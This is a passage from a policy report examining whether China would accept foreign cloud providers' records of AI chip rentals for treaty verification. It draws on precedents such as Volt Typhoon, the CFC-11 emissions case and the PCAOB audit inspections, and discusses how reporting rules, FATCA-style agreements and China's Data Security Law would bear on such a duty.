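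The clearest danger for the companies is sanctions. Suppose a Malaysian data centre reports that a Chinese customer rents 1,000 H100s. The report could confirm China's declaration, but it would also identify a rental above the American licensing threshold of about 750 chips. China would then be helping to enforce a rule it calls coercive. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups and investors "without any factual basis" over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Any promise to keep verification apart from sanctions would come from Bessent, whose department imposes the sanctions.

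### Reasons to accept

China might accept the records if they supported its own account. Suppose Washington suspects that a Chinese developer rents 50,000 H100s abroad, while China declares 20,000, including 12,000 from American providers. If those providers' files also show 12,000, Chinese officials can cite an American source that supports their figure. The match would be weak evidence about the other 8,000, or about any rentals China had left out. A government that wanted to cheat would declare its American rentals accurately, knowing Washington could check them, and hide the rentals it had made elsewhere.

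The records would help China more in an argument about a particular company. If providers had to report every quarter, American officials would have much less choice about which files to release.

China would also want information about American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so the records of a few cloud providers would reveal a good deal about two of the strongest AI laboratories. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so rental records would miss most of the computing power they use for themselves. China would learn little unless the reports covered domestic customers, because American developers do most of their work with American providers at home.

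China might also accept the records as part of a larger bargain. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the French bank Natixis, said during the November summit in Shenzhen that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If Chinese companies could rent advanced chips only by allowing checks on how they used them, some might accept the checks rather than go without the chips. Neither government has publicly offered that exchange.

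Some of these reasons favour acceptance and others rejection, and China's past conduct is a better guide to what it would do. In three cases China rejected or questioned foreign information, or withdrew from the system that collected it. In two others it changed its rules or behaviour in response to foreign demands or measurements.

### Volt Typhoon

On 24 May 2023 Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand accused a Chinese state hacking group, which Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, of breaking into American critical infrastructure, including networks in Guam. The next day Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, called the report "a patchwork with a broken chain of evidence" and said a company's involvement showed that Washington was using new channels for disinformation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry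 Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on May 25, 2023*). After American authorities dismantled a network of hacked routers in January 2024, the ministry again complained that they had no valid evidence (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on February 1, 2024*).

CVERC then published three counter-reports with a national engineering laboratory and the Chinese security company 360, in April, July and October 2024. The first, *Volt Typhoon* (2024), used the digital fingerprints of malicious files that Microsoft and the five governments had published, 29 in all after removing duplicates. The analysts found 13 of them on VirusTotal, a malware database that Google owns. VirusTotal linked those files to five IP addresses. All five also appeared in a report by the security company ThreatMon on the ransomware gang Dark Power. The analysts concluded that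 Volt Typhoon was more likely to be a criminal group than an arm of the Chinese state.

They fairly complained that Microsoft and the five governments had published signs of the intrusions but not their reasons for blaming Beijing. The link to Dark Power is much weaker. The five addresses appear to belong to Microsoft and two companies that deliver web content. Ordinary Windows computers contact such addresses all the time, so unrelated files can easily share them. ThreatMon later said that its early list had contained mistakes, a statement CVERC attributed to American pressure. *China's Influence Ops*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of an American security company, found no new evidence in the October report.

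Chinese officials may have been less dismissive in private. The Wall Street Journal, relying on unnamed sources, reported that a Chinese official at a secret meeting in December 2024 made indirect remarks that most of the American delegation took as a tacit admission of China's role in hacking U.S. infrastructure. The security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes the report in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The meeting took place in Geneva, and the Chinese side connected the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

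If the account is right, better evidence would probably not have changed China's public answer. Agreeing with Microsoft would have meant admitting that the state had entered the networks of American ports and water utilities, while denying it did China little harm. Publicly accusing the Chinese state is therefore a poor way to find out whether its officials believe the evidence in cloud records.

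### The limit on North Korean oil

In December 2017 the UN Security Council, with China voting in favor, limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. Countries that supplied any had to report the amounts to a committee of all 15 Council members, which decides by consensus. China and Russia reported deliveries below the limit.

In July 2018 the United States told the committee that North Korea had already exceeded the cap. It listed 89 visits by tankers to North Korean ports between 1 January and 30 May, and said the ships had picked up oil from other vessels at sea. American officials did not know how full each tanker was, so they calculated the total for several cases. It came to just over 500,000 barrels if the tankers were one-third full, and nearly 1.4 million if they were 90% full.

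The United States asked the committee to declare the limit breached and tell all countries to stop deliveries for the year. Russia asked for more information on each alleged transfer, and China supported the request, saying members needed more facts to judge for themselves. Their objections blocked the declaration.

The request was reasonable, because the conclusion depended on assumptions about cargoes and the United States had not shared everything it knew. But in March 2019 the UN's own panel of experts, which included a Chinese member, reported a massive increase in illegal transfers at sea. In June the United States and more than 20 other countries made a similar complaint about that year's deliveries, and China and Russia blocked action again.

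China also had a political reason to hesitate, because it did not want sanctions to destabilise North Korea. Later in 2019 it joined Russia in proposing to relax them. It is therefore hard to tell how much the quality of the evidence mattered. The committee needed consensus, so China could keep asking for more proof without having to say what would be enough.

### The UN arms register

Governments voluntarily report their yearly imports and exports of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. Each sale should appear in both the seller's and the buyer's reports, so other governments can compare them. China took part from the first reports in 1993.

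China stopped reporting to the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1998 because the United States had included its weapons deliveries to Taiwan. China objected that the sales were illegal and that the register was for sovereign states, which in its view Taiwan is not, but it did not claim that the American figures were wrong. In September 2007 China announced that it would resume reporting because the United States had stopped listing the sales.

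A cloud treaty could run into the same problem because providers' customer files normally include a country, and many will list "Taiwan" in that field. If the verification body copied that entry into a list of states, China might withdraw even though it accepted all the numbers. Negotiators could avoid this by having the report identify companies by registration number and leave out political status.

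### American inspections of Chinese audit files

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, and its inspectors read the auditors' working papers, which contain the evidence behind the published accounts. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented the board from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and the protection of state secrets.

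In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. A year later the board formally determined that Chinese authorities were blocking its inspections, which put about 200 Chinese companies at risk of losing their American listings.

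Under an agreement China signed with the board on 26 August 2022, American inspectors could choose which audit firms and audits to examine, see complete working papers and interview staff. The Chinese securities regulator emphasised that the terms bound both sides equally, that China could also inspect firms in the United States, that the Americans would obtain documents through Chinese regulators, and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. For some sensitive information, inspectors could read the papers but not take copies.

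More than 30 members of the board's staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. They examined eight audits, four by KPMG's mainland firm and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December 2022 the board announced that it had received complete access. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four by PwC. The findings were embarrassing, but China did not end the agreement over them.

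China had prepared for the inspections. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and the insurer China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure reduced the number of politically sensitive files American inspectors might ask for in later years. Under a cloud treaty, China might similarly move military or state-funded work to its own data centres before the first report was due.

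### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, with minor exemptions. In May 2018 *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al.), a study led by scientists at an American government agency, reported that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012. The data suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published evidence that Chinese foam makers were using the gas.

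Scientists narrowed down the source by measuring CFC-11 at stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, then using weather models to work out where the wind had carried it from. Rigby and colleagues concluded in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) that yearly emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. They placed the increase mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. It accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in emissions.

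Chinese officials did not accept every part of the accusation, and they described the illegal production they had found as small and scattered. But the environment ministry inspected more than 1,000 foam and chemical companies in 2018, found some using CFC-11, closed illegal workshops and later expanded its own monitoring. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park and colleagues, 2021) used measurements from the same stations and found that by 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to about their level before the increase.

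China had reasons to act besides the measurements. The Montreal Protocol's fund had agreed to pay it $150 million to close its CFC factories, and the other members could ask whether the factories had closed. The ministry could also blame private companies for breaking Chinese law, and prosecuting them made the state look as if it was enforcing the treaty.

### What separates refusal from accommodation

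The table compares the features that might explain China's responses.

| Case | Main source of the information | Who stood accused | Cost to China of refusing | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon, 2023–24 | Microsoft and five allied governments | The Chinese state | Low | Public denial and counter-reports |
| North Korean oil, 2018–19 | American intelligence | North Korea and the ships supplying it | Low, because China could block a decision | Request for more proof |
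| Arms register, 1998–2007 | Reports by the US government | Nobody | Low, because the register is voluntary | Withdrawal, then return |
| Audit files, 2022 | Chinese auditors' own papers | Nobody at first, later audit firms | High, with about 200 listings at risk | Access through Chinese regulators |
| CFC-11, 2018–19 | Published measurements of the air | Private Chinese companies | Moderate | Inspections and closures |

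In all five cases, China's decision fits what it stood to lose by refusing. The audit dispute is the strongest evidence because the same American board had asked for much the same access for years, and the main change between China's refusal and its agreement was a law that threatened Chinese companies' listings. China's return to the arms register also followed a single identifiable change, but there the United States gave up the Taiwan entries that China objected to.

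In both cases of accommodation, Chinese authorities acted as intermediaries. Regulators handed over the audit papers, and the environment ministry inspected the foam factories. Their role would be smaller with cloud records, because Washington can already compel Microsoft or Amazon to produce their files, whereas the audit papers were in China and American inspectors needed its help to get them. China's national authority could still receive each record before the verification body considered it, check it against the customer's invoices and explain any difference. China could then correct a mistake or discipline a company before having to answer a public accusation.

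Neutral measurement seems to have helped with CFC-11. American scientists raised the alarm, but anyone could examine the published measurements, and South Korean and Japanese stations supplied much of the evidence of where the emissions came from. No government could easily have altered the gas reaching all the stations. The audit agreement worked even though the inspectors came from an American regulator. A UN panel with a Chinese member did not end China's objections over North Korean oil. Neutrality may therefore make evidence harder to dismiss without being necessary or sufficient for China to accept it.

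Equal treatment alone does not distinguish the cases, because the oil limit bound every country and every government could use the arms register on the same terms. Chinese officials still insisted on equal treatment in the audit agreement, even though China has little need to inspect American auditors. A reciprocal duty for cloud records might similarly let Chinese officials present disclosure at home as an exchange between equals. That would probably not be enough if China could refuse without consequences.

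The November rule has made it easier for China to refuse in one respect. When Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad, Washington could have made continued access depend on disclosure. Companies that have already lost access no longer have that incentive. Washington could recreate it by licensing rentals for customers from countries that report, much as American listings depended on audit inspections. China would have less reason to accept if reporting only exposed the remaining rentals.

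Five cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. In both accommodations, China stood to lose something by refusing, Chinese officials did part of the work, and any wrongdoers were private companies, so we can't tell whether China would have acted if one of these features had been missing. The five cases are also well known because they became disputes, so they leave out foreign data that Chinese officials quietly accepted or ignored. Computing power for AI matters more to both governments than insulating foam or audit papers, so China might refuse even if it stood to lose a lot.

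The North Korean case is the closest parallel to cloud records, which makes it the least encouraging. States declared their own deliveries, and a rival government used its intelligence to argue that the true total was higher. The calculation depended on how full the tankers were, as a cloud calculation would depend on how heavily a customer had used its reserved chips. China asked for more information, and the committee never reached a finding.

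## Writing a reporting duty that binds every country's providers

A treaty on cloud records would bind governments, and each government would then have to pass a law binding its own companies. If Malaysia joined but passed no law, it would breach the treaty, while a data centre in Johor that reported nothing would break no rule. The treaty therefore has to specify what each country's law must require, in enough detail that officials can compare the resulting reports.

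Agreements on bank accounts give an idea of the detail involved. The United States has made them with about 100 governments under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a 2010 law aimed at Americans who hide money abroad. The US Treasury's template for these agreements, *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014), contains nearly 40 definitions before the first obligation. According to a footnote, some partner governments wanted the definition of exempt institutions to stay as it was on the day they signed, while the United States preferred one that followed later changes in US regulations.

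Negotiators would face the same choice over TPP, which BIS defines. If the treaty borrowed whatever definition BIS was using, Washington could change what Chinese providers had to report by amending its own rules. If the treaty fixed the definition permanently, chip designers would soon make it obsolete. The parties could put the definition in an annex and amend it jointly, though any of them could then hold up an update.

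### Who counts as a provider

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would require cloud providers to identify their customers. It covers any service that supplies processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice, including free trials and machines reserved for a single customer. It does not cover a company that sells only access to a finished model, because that company's customers cannot install software.

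A treaty could borrow most of this wording, but the draft has two gaps. It covers services "offered to a consumer", so it would miss a cloud company's own AI laboratory. It might also miss a data centre whose customer supplies the chips. Some of Oracle's customers bring their own hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. If a Chinese company did so, Oracle could argue that it was selling only space, power and maintenance. The treaty could cover both cases by defining a provider as any company that operates AI chips for another company or for its own group.

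The company that uses the chips may also not be the one that signs the contract. Datasection, the Japanese provider in the Tencent contract, deals with its customer through a Tokyo intermediary called NowNaw, according to Financial Times sources cited by the Russian site ServerNews in *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. If Datasection had to name only its direct customer, it might report a Japanese company and no Chinese one. Under the Model 1A template, a bank must look past an agent or nominee and treat the person behind the account as its holder. A cloud treaty could likewise require providers to name the company that uses the chips and resellers to pass that name on.

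Drafters would also have to decide when a customer is Chinese. BIS looks at where the ultimate parent is headquartered. The FATCA template treats companies as related when one owns more than 50% of the other. The U.S. Department of Commerce wanted providers to identify individuals who owned at least 25% of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. Suppose a Shenzhen developer owns 40% of a Singapore company and chooses its managers. A 50% test would miss the connection, but a 25% test would find it if it covered corporate shareholders. A test based only on control would find it if the provider learned who chose the managers.

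### What size of rental counts

A treaty could set its reporting threshold by the size of the training run or by the size of the rental. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used training runs, starting at 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to BIS, supported that figure as a starting point. But a provider can apply a training-run threshold only if it knows or guesses that the customer is training a model, whereas the contract states the size of the rental.

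The figures also differ greatly in strictness. A customer with 750 H100s, the number at BIS's licensing threshold, would need more than four years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations.

A lower threshold makes it harder for a customer to escape reporting by splitting its rentals among providers. Suppose a treaty limited each company to 120 million TPP abroad, and providers reported every rental above 12 million. To exceed the limit without appearing in any report, a company would have to rent from at least 11 providers. If providers reported rentals above 3 million TPP, it would need at least 41. But 3 million TPP is about 190 H100s, so providers would also have to report many customers of no interest.

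Heim and Egan suggested two ways to detect this practice, which they call structuring. Every six months, providers could tell the government how much computing power they were contracting to each region, which would show a surge in smaller rentals without naming customers. Providers could also compare their near-threshold customers using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the names they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The verification body could organise the same comparison among providers in different countries, if they all identified each customer in the same way.

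A rental's size also depends on when the provider measures it. If a company rents 12,000 chips for the first 30 days of a 90-day quarter, the provider could truthfully report 12,000 chips as the peak, 4,000 as the average or none on the last day. Tax authorities that exchange bank data usually ask for the year-end balance, but a developer can finish a training run and return the chips before a fixed reporting date. A treaty would need providers to report both the peak and the total chip-hours.

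### What providers report, and when

Providers should collect more than they report. The U.S. Department of Commerce would have made them record a foreign customer's name, address, owners, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses from which it managed its account. They would have had to keep this information for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. An inspector investigating a shell company might need all of it, but the verification body could compare a rental with a state's declaration using much less:

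- the customer's registration number and ultimate parent;
- the provider and the data centre, each with a permanent identifier;
- the chip model, the number of chips reserved and their TPP;
- the chip-hours used, and the dates on which use began and ended;
- any reseller between the provider and the user.

Providers have to report reserved and used capacity separately, so that officials do not mistake one for the other. They can leave out prices, and also future bookings, which would reveal a developer's training plans.

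Governments have used or proposed several reporting schedules. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, a provider would have had 15 calendar days to report that a foreign customer had trained a large model that could help in cyberattacks (Nixon Peabody, *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service*, 2024). The 15 days would run from the training or from when the provider knew of it, and being aware that it was highly probable would count as knowing. BIS now wants its chip-shipment reports every month, and banks usually report once a year.

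Quarterly reports could confirm or contradict a declaration, but they would come too late to stop a training run. DeepSeek's final run for V3 would have taken its 2,048 chips about eight weeks. If a similar run began on 1 January and providers had 30 days after the quarter to file, the verification body would learn of it at the end of April, two months after it ended. A 15-day notice would be faster, but a missing notice could mean either that the customer trained nothing or that the provider didn't recognise the training. With regular reports, a provider that claims to have no large foreign customers has to put that in writing, and an inspector can later prove the claim false.

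### Through the government or straight to the verification body

Under FATCA's Model 1, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under Model 2, they report to the IRS directly. Clearstream, a securities-settlement company, says Model 2 was meant for countries whose own laws made compliance difficult, and that it has no reciprocal form. The template for countries without a tax treaty, *FATCA Model 2 Agreement No TIEA or DTC* (2014), also provides for information exchange on request, so the two governments still deal with each other over particular accounts.

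China would probably insist on the indirect route for its own providers, since its officials acted as intermediaries in the audit agreement. Hong Kong accepted Model 2 in 2014, so there is a precedent on Chinese territory for banks reporting directly to a foreign authority. But those banks were reporting American customers to the United States, whereas Alibaba would be reporting to an international body on customers that Beijing might prefer to keep hidden.

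If reports reach the verification body through a national authority that can correct errors, that authority could also delete a customer from a report, and the verification body would have no way to notice. Providers could instead send the same report to both at once. The national authority could then have, for example, 30 days to add corrections next to the original figures. This would make tampering after submission visible, but a government could still tell a company what to report.

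### Headquarters, location or control of the chips

When a rental involves several countries, the treaty has to specify which one must collect the report. The options are the country where the provider has its headquarters, the country where the data centre stands and the country whose export law controls the chips. In the simplest version of the Datasection case, a Chinese firm uses American chips that Datasection, a Japanese company, operates in Osaka. Datasection would file one report in Tokyo under either of the first two rules, and would report to Washington under the third.

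Datasection is also building a site in Sydney, and Tencent will be its main user, according to ServerNews' account of the Financial Times report. Japan is responsible for that site under a headquarters rule, Australia is under a location rule, and the report again goes to Washington under a chip rule.

| Arrangement | Headquarters rule | Location rule | Chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent at Datasection, Osaka | Japan | Japan | United States |
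| Tencent at Datasection, Sydney | Japan | Australia | United States |
| Tencent at Oracle, South-East Asia | United States | Host country | United States, if the chips are American |
| Invented case: a Chinese firm using Huawei chips at Alibaba, Malaysia | China | Malaysia | China |

The Oracle row covers a reported five-year lease of about 100,000 chips, signed before BIS's November rule. Neither company has identified the chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

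If a treaty applied all three rules, Japan, Australia and the United States would each submit a report on the Sydney site, and adding the reports together would count its 10,000 chips as 30,000. All three reports would come from Datasection's files, so they could not independently confirm each other. Permanent identifiers for data centres and contracts would let the verification body remove the duplicates.

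The headquarters rule suits large companies that already keep central accounts, and it stops them from avoiding the duty by building in a country outside the treaty. But a provider could move its headquarters, and a host government would learn nothing about a foreign company's customers on its territory.

FATCA mostly assigns responsibility for a bank branch by its location. For example, under the Model 1A template, France would be responsible for the French branches of foreign banks but not for French banks' branches abroad. If every country has an agreement, each branch reports once. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their imports of graphics processors also goes by location. But a location rule can miss a rental split across a border. If a customer rents 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Singapore from the same provider, each country would count 8 million TPP, below a threshold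 of 12 million, although the customer has 16 million in total. The provider would have to add up all its sites before deciding whether the rental counts, then report each site to the country it is in.

BIS already attaches a duty to the chips that applies to whoever holds them, including a foreign operator that had no part in importing them, as WilmerHale explains. A supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the buyer that any later change to a prohibited use will need BIS's permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A duty attached to chips reaches providers in countries that would never sign a treaty, and Washington can enforce it by withholding chips. But a reporting duty of this kind would give Washington most of the world's reports, so Beijing would have good reason to call it long-arm jurisdiction. China could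 claim the same right over Huawei's chips, but BIS warned in May 2025 that companies using them risked breaching American export controls, so both governments might demand the reports.

Location is probably the best main rule, because the host government can inspect the building without another country's permission. When the host has not joined, the headquarters country could collect the report. A Malaysian company with a data centre in a non-member country would then still have to report, but only the chip rule would cover a company from one non-member operating in another.

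Providers may also arrange their business to stay outside a national law. ServerNews reports that Datasection was taking steps to avoid falling under some Japanese laws, including those on currency control. The currency law is presumably the foreign-exchange act, which also contains Japan's export controls.

### Why the same duty can be unequal

Suppose American providers host 100 units of computing power that Chinese companies rent, and Chinese providers host 5 units that American companies rent. The figures here and in the next table are invented. If each country's providers must report their customers from the other country, China learns about 5 units of American use and the United States learns about 100 units of Chinese use. The same duty therefore discloses 20 times as much Chinese use as American use.

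Including European and Gulf providers could make the result less lopsided. If they host 30 units for Chinese companies and 60 for American ones, the totals rise from 100 and 5 to 130 and 65. The ratio falls from 20 to 2 because American developers do more business with those providers than with Alibaba or Huawei.

Reporting every large customer, whatever its nationality, would change it again. Suppose American providers also supply 900 units to American companies, and Chinese providers supply 400 to Chinese companies.

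| Who reports what | Disclosed about Chinese companies | Disclosed about American companies |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese providers report the other side's customers | 100 | 5 |
| European and Gulf providers also report both sides' customers | 130 | 65 |
| All these providers report all large customers | 530 | 965 |

The last version would probably appeal to China most, but it would be the hardest to sell in Washington. American companies would have to let an international body see what they rented from other American companies at home. Congress has not required them to report that even to the Commerce Department, whose 2024 proposal did not cover domestic customers.

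Each provider could add its total number of chips to its report without naming anyone. In the invented example, if American providers owned 1,800 units and reported 1,000 under large customers' names, 800 would remain for small customers and the providers' own work. If Chinese providers owned 600 and reported 405, 195 would remain. The verification body would know the most that either side could be hiding in its providers' reported fleets. The totals would include Google's internal use but miss Meta, unless the treaty covered companies that run large data centres only for themselves. China may object more to reporting the total than the names, since it has reasons to keep its total uncertain.

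Simultaneous exchange addresses a different fear, that one government will collect the other's reports and then find a reason to withhold its own. Both governments would deposit their reports with the verification body, which would open them only once it had both sets. China would still disclose 100 units and receive 5, but if Washington stopped cooperating, China would have given up at most one quarter's data. Exchanging equal amounts, say 5 units for 5, would look fairer but leave 95% of the Chinese rentals out of the comparison.

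### Keeping verification apart from punishment

Use limitation is a promise to use data given for verification only for that purpose. Without it, a provider that reported a Chinese customer could be admitting to an export violation. BIS dates its ban on renting to such customers to 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), so a report covering past years could expose a provider to penalties for contracts its lawyers had approved.

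A provider's incentive to keep quiet can be estimated from rental prices. At the roughly $2.80 an hour that Tom's Hardware gives for a one-year H100 contract, 1,000 chips bring in about $24.5 million a year. If the provider would lose the contract by reporting the rental, and had a 10% chance of being caught if it didn't report, a fine would have to exceed $245 million to make reporting the better choice. The real figure would be lower because the provider would lose only its profit, not all the revenue, but it might also lose future chip deliveries by reporting, which would raise the figure.

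The FATCA agreements limit how governments may use the information they receive. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Washington offered the reciprocal version only to governments that it judged able to keep the information confidential and use it only for tax. Under a cloud treaty, the United States and China would both have to promise not to use the reports for export controls, sanctions or commercial advantage. China's promise would be needed because its officials could pass American developers' plans to Chinese competitors.

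Such a promise is difficult to enforce once an official has read the report. An export-control officer who learned that a data centre in Johor had a large Chinese customer could subpoena the supplier and claim to have found the customer that way. In American criminal law, prosecutors who compel a witness to testify under immunity must later prove that their evidence came from an independent source. A treaty could put the same burden on export-control agencies. The verification body could also tell governments only whether a declaration matched the reports, and withhold the names unless it found a serious discrepancy.

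Chinese officials would have reason to doubt even a promise written into American law. Tax law limits what the IRS can give to other agencies, but in 2025 the IRS gave immigration officials the addresses of tens of thousands of taxpayers. A federal judge blocked further sharing that November.

Washington could remove much of the problem by making the reported rentals legal. BIS could treat Chinese rentals up to an agreed size as it already treats commercial recommender systems, requiring a report instead of a licence. Without a change like this, Washington would be promising to ignore evidence of conduct it had just prohibited, which Congress would be unlikely to accept.

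### What bank reporting shows

FATCA obliges foreign banks to identify their American customers and report them. A bank that refuses can have 30% of certain income from the United States withheld. The Asian Bankers Association describes this threat of withholding as the system's basic framework. Banks needed access to American markets, so Washington did not first have to persuade every government that the duty was fair. Governments then negotiated agreements to make compliance easier for their banks.

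Reciprocity remains incomplete. Under the Model 1A template, a partner's banks report accounts belonging to Americans and to foreign companies that Americans control. American banks report accounts belonging to the partner's residents if the account earns more than $10 of interest a year or receives certain other American income, but they do not have to look for residents who hold accounts through companies. A French bank should therefore report an American who holds an account there through a Panamanian company, but a Delaware bank would not report a French resident who did the same.

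In its agreement with India, the American government acknowledged the need for equivalent levels of exchange and promised to support the necessary legislation, according to Tax Management India's *Mutual Commitment to Continue to Enhance the Effectiveness of Information Exchange*. The Obama administration asked Congress several times for such a law, but Congress did not pass one. Chinese negotiators would know this history, because the Treasury has listed China since June 2014 as having agreed in substance to a Model 1 text, though the two governments had still not signed it a decade later. They could reasonably refuse to send any provider's reports until Congress had imposed an equal duty on American providers.

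The Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2014, is closer to what a cloud treaty would need. Navigant's *Combatting Offshore Tax Evasion* describes FATCA Model 1 as very similar to it. More than 100 jurisdictions apply the standard, and their banks look for customers resident in any participating country, not just one. China began exchanging data under it in 2018. The United States does not take part, so a foreigner can still avoid it by opening an account in Delaware. Developers could likewise avoid a computing treaty by using a large cloud market outside it.

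The standard shows that China will accept regular, automatic reports about its residents from foreign companies, and that Chinese banks can supply the same reports about foreigners. Under the agreement behind it, data flows between two countries only if each has named the other as a partner, so a cloud treaty on that model could begin without universal trust. But if China and the United States declined to name each other, they would not exchange reports, and theirs is the exchange that matters most.

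The comparison fails because the two kinds of report need different recipients. When a Swiss bank reports on a Chinese customer, the data goes to the Chinese tax authority, which wants to find the hidden money. If a Japanese provider's report on Tencent went only to Beijing, it would help an honest Chinese government complete its declaration, but a dishonest one would learn what Japan knew. So a rival government or the verification body has to see the report as well, and China gains no tax revenue in return.

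Governments also use tax data to punish the people it identifies. A rule limiting the data to tax purposes therefore leaves its main use intact, but a cloud treaty would have to rule out the penalties that providers and customers fear most.

Tax authorities receive data on millions of accounts and can tolerate some errors. But only a few dozen companies may rent enough chips to matter, so one missing customer could change the conclusion about a whole country. The companies would also be easy to guess even if the reports left out their names.

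### What proposals for AI agreements ask states to declare

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that states begin by declaring where their AI chips are. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. The declarations would therefore cover the chips and their locations, and would not need to identify who rents them.

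Who uses the chips matters more in their proposal for checking that nobody has trained a model above an agreed size. Each data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would verify enough entries to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a violation. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days. That is 21.6 million chip-hours, and if inspectors verify 20 million, the remaining 1.6 million could have performed at most about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, far below a limit of 10²⁶. But a customer could combine those hours with unexplained hours at other data centres, and inspectors would need rental records to find that one company had used both.

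Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support and say most of the technical methods they discuss need years of development, though inspections could often replace them. They also argue that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries makes verification easier, because fewer governments have to take part. On that view, an agreement could start with the United States, China and the main host countries for rented chips, and add other countries once they had enough computing power to matter.

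The reports Heim and Egan proposed would go only to the American government, although they recommended working with other countries because customers could otherwise move to less regulated providers. They advised against a blanket restriction on Chinese customers and warned that an overly broad one could erode American advantages, including access to intelligence. A Chinese negotiator would probably quote that warning when asking who else would read the reports.

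## Whether national law would let providers report

A cloud provider could break its own country's law by filing a report that a treaty requires. Several countries have blocking laws, which forbid companies to hand data to foreign authorities without domestic approval. Most of these laws allow disclosures under treaties, but legislators usually wrote them with foreign courts and police in mind, not an international verification body. If providers already report the figures to a ministry at home, the ministry needs much less new law to pass them on.

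### China's Data Security Law

China's main blocking provision is Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which took effect on 1 September 2021. According to *Translation* (2021) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, Chinese authorities handle requests for data from foreign courts and law-enforcement bodies under Chinese law and "treaties or agreements concluded or participated in by the PRC", or under "the principle of equality and reciprocity". The article also forbids organisations and individuals in China to give such bodies data stored on the mainland unless Chinese authorities approve. In serious cases a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and lose its business licence. Alibaba could easily pay the fine but could not run a cloud business without the licence.

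It is less clear whether a treaty would free a company from asking for approval. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, reads Article 36 as requiring approval when no treaty, intergovernmental agreement or reciprocity applies. But in DigiChina's translation, the treaty wording applies to officials, and the ban on companies providing data without approval has no exception. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for practising lawyers, also describes the ban without an exception. If Alibaba needed approval for every quarterly report, Beijing could block an awkward one without leaving the treaty. Negotiators could avoid this by asking China to approve all the reports when it ratifies.

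The verification body probably does not count as a foreign law-enforcement body under the wording of Article 36, which covers the institutions of foreign countries. An international organisation that China had joined would not be such an institution. Chinese drafters name international organisations when they want to include them. For example, Article 14 of State Council Decree 834, the supply-chain security rules of April 2026, provides for investigations of "foreign states, regions, or international organizations" that discriminate against China (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers*, 2026).

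Chinese officials could still argue that a body with American members would pass the data to Washington. Lawyers have also read Article 36 broadly. *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), by the American law firm Jones Day, discusses its effect on foreign parties collecting evidence for civil disputes, who are not officials. The question of whether Article 36 applies would hardly arise if Chinese providers reported to their own ministry, because it restricts companies and leaves the decision to the authorities.

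Article 36 also covers only data stored on the mainland. If Alibaba stored its records about a customer in Johor on a Malaysian server, the article would not cover them, but it would if Alibaba's billing system ran in Hangzhou. Storing the records abroad would still leave some risk, because the law also lets China pursue anyone whose handling of data abroad harms its national security.

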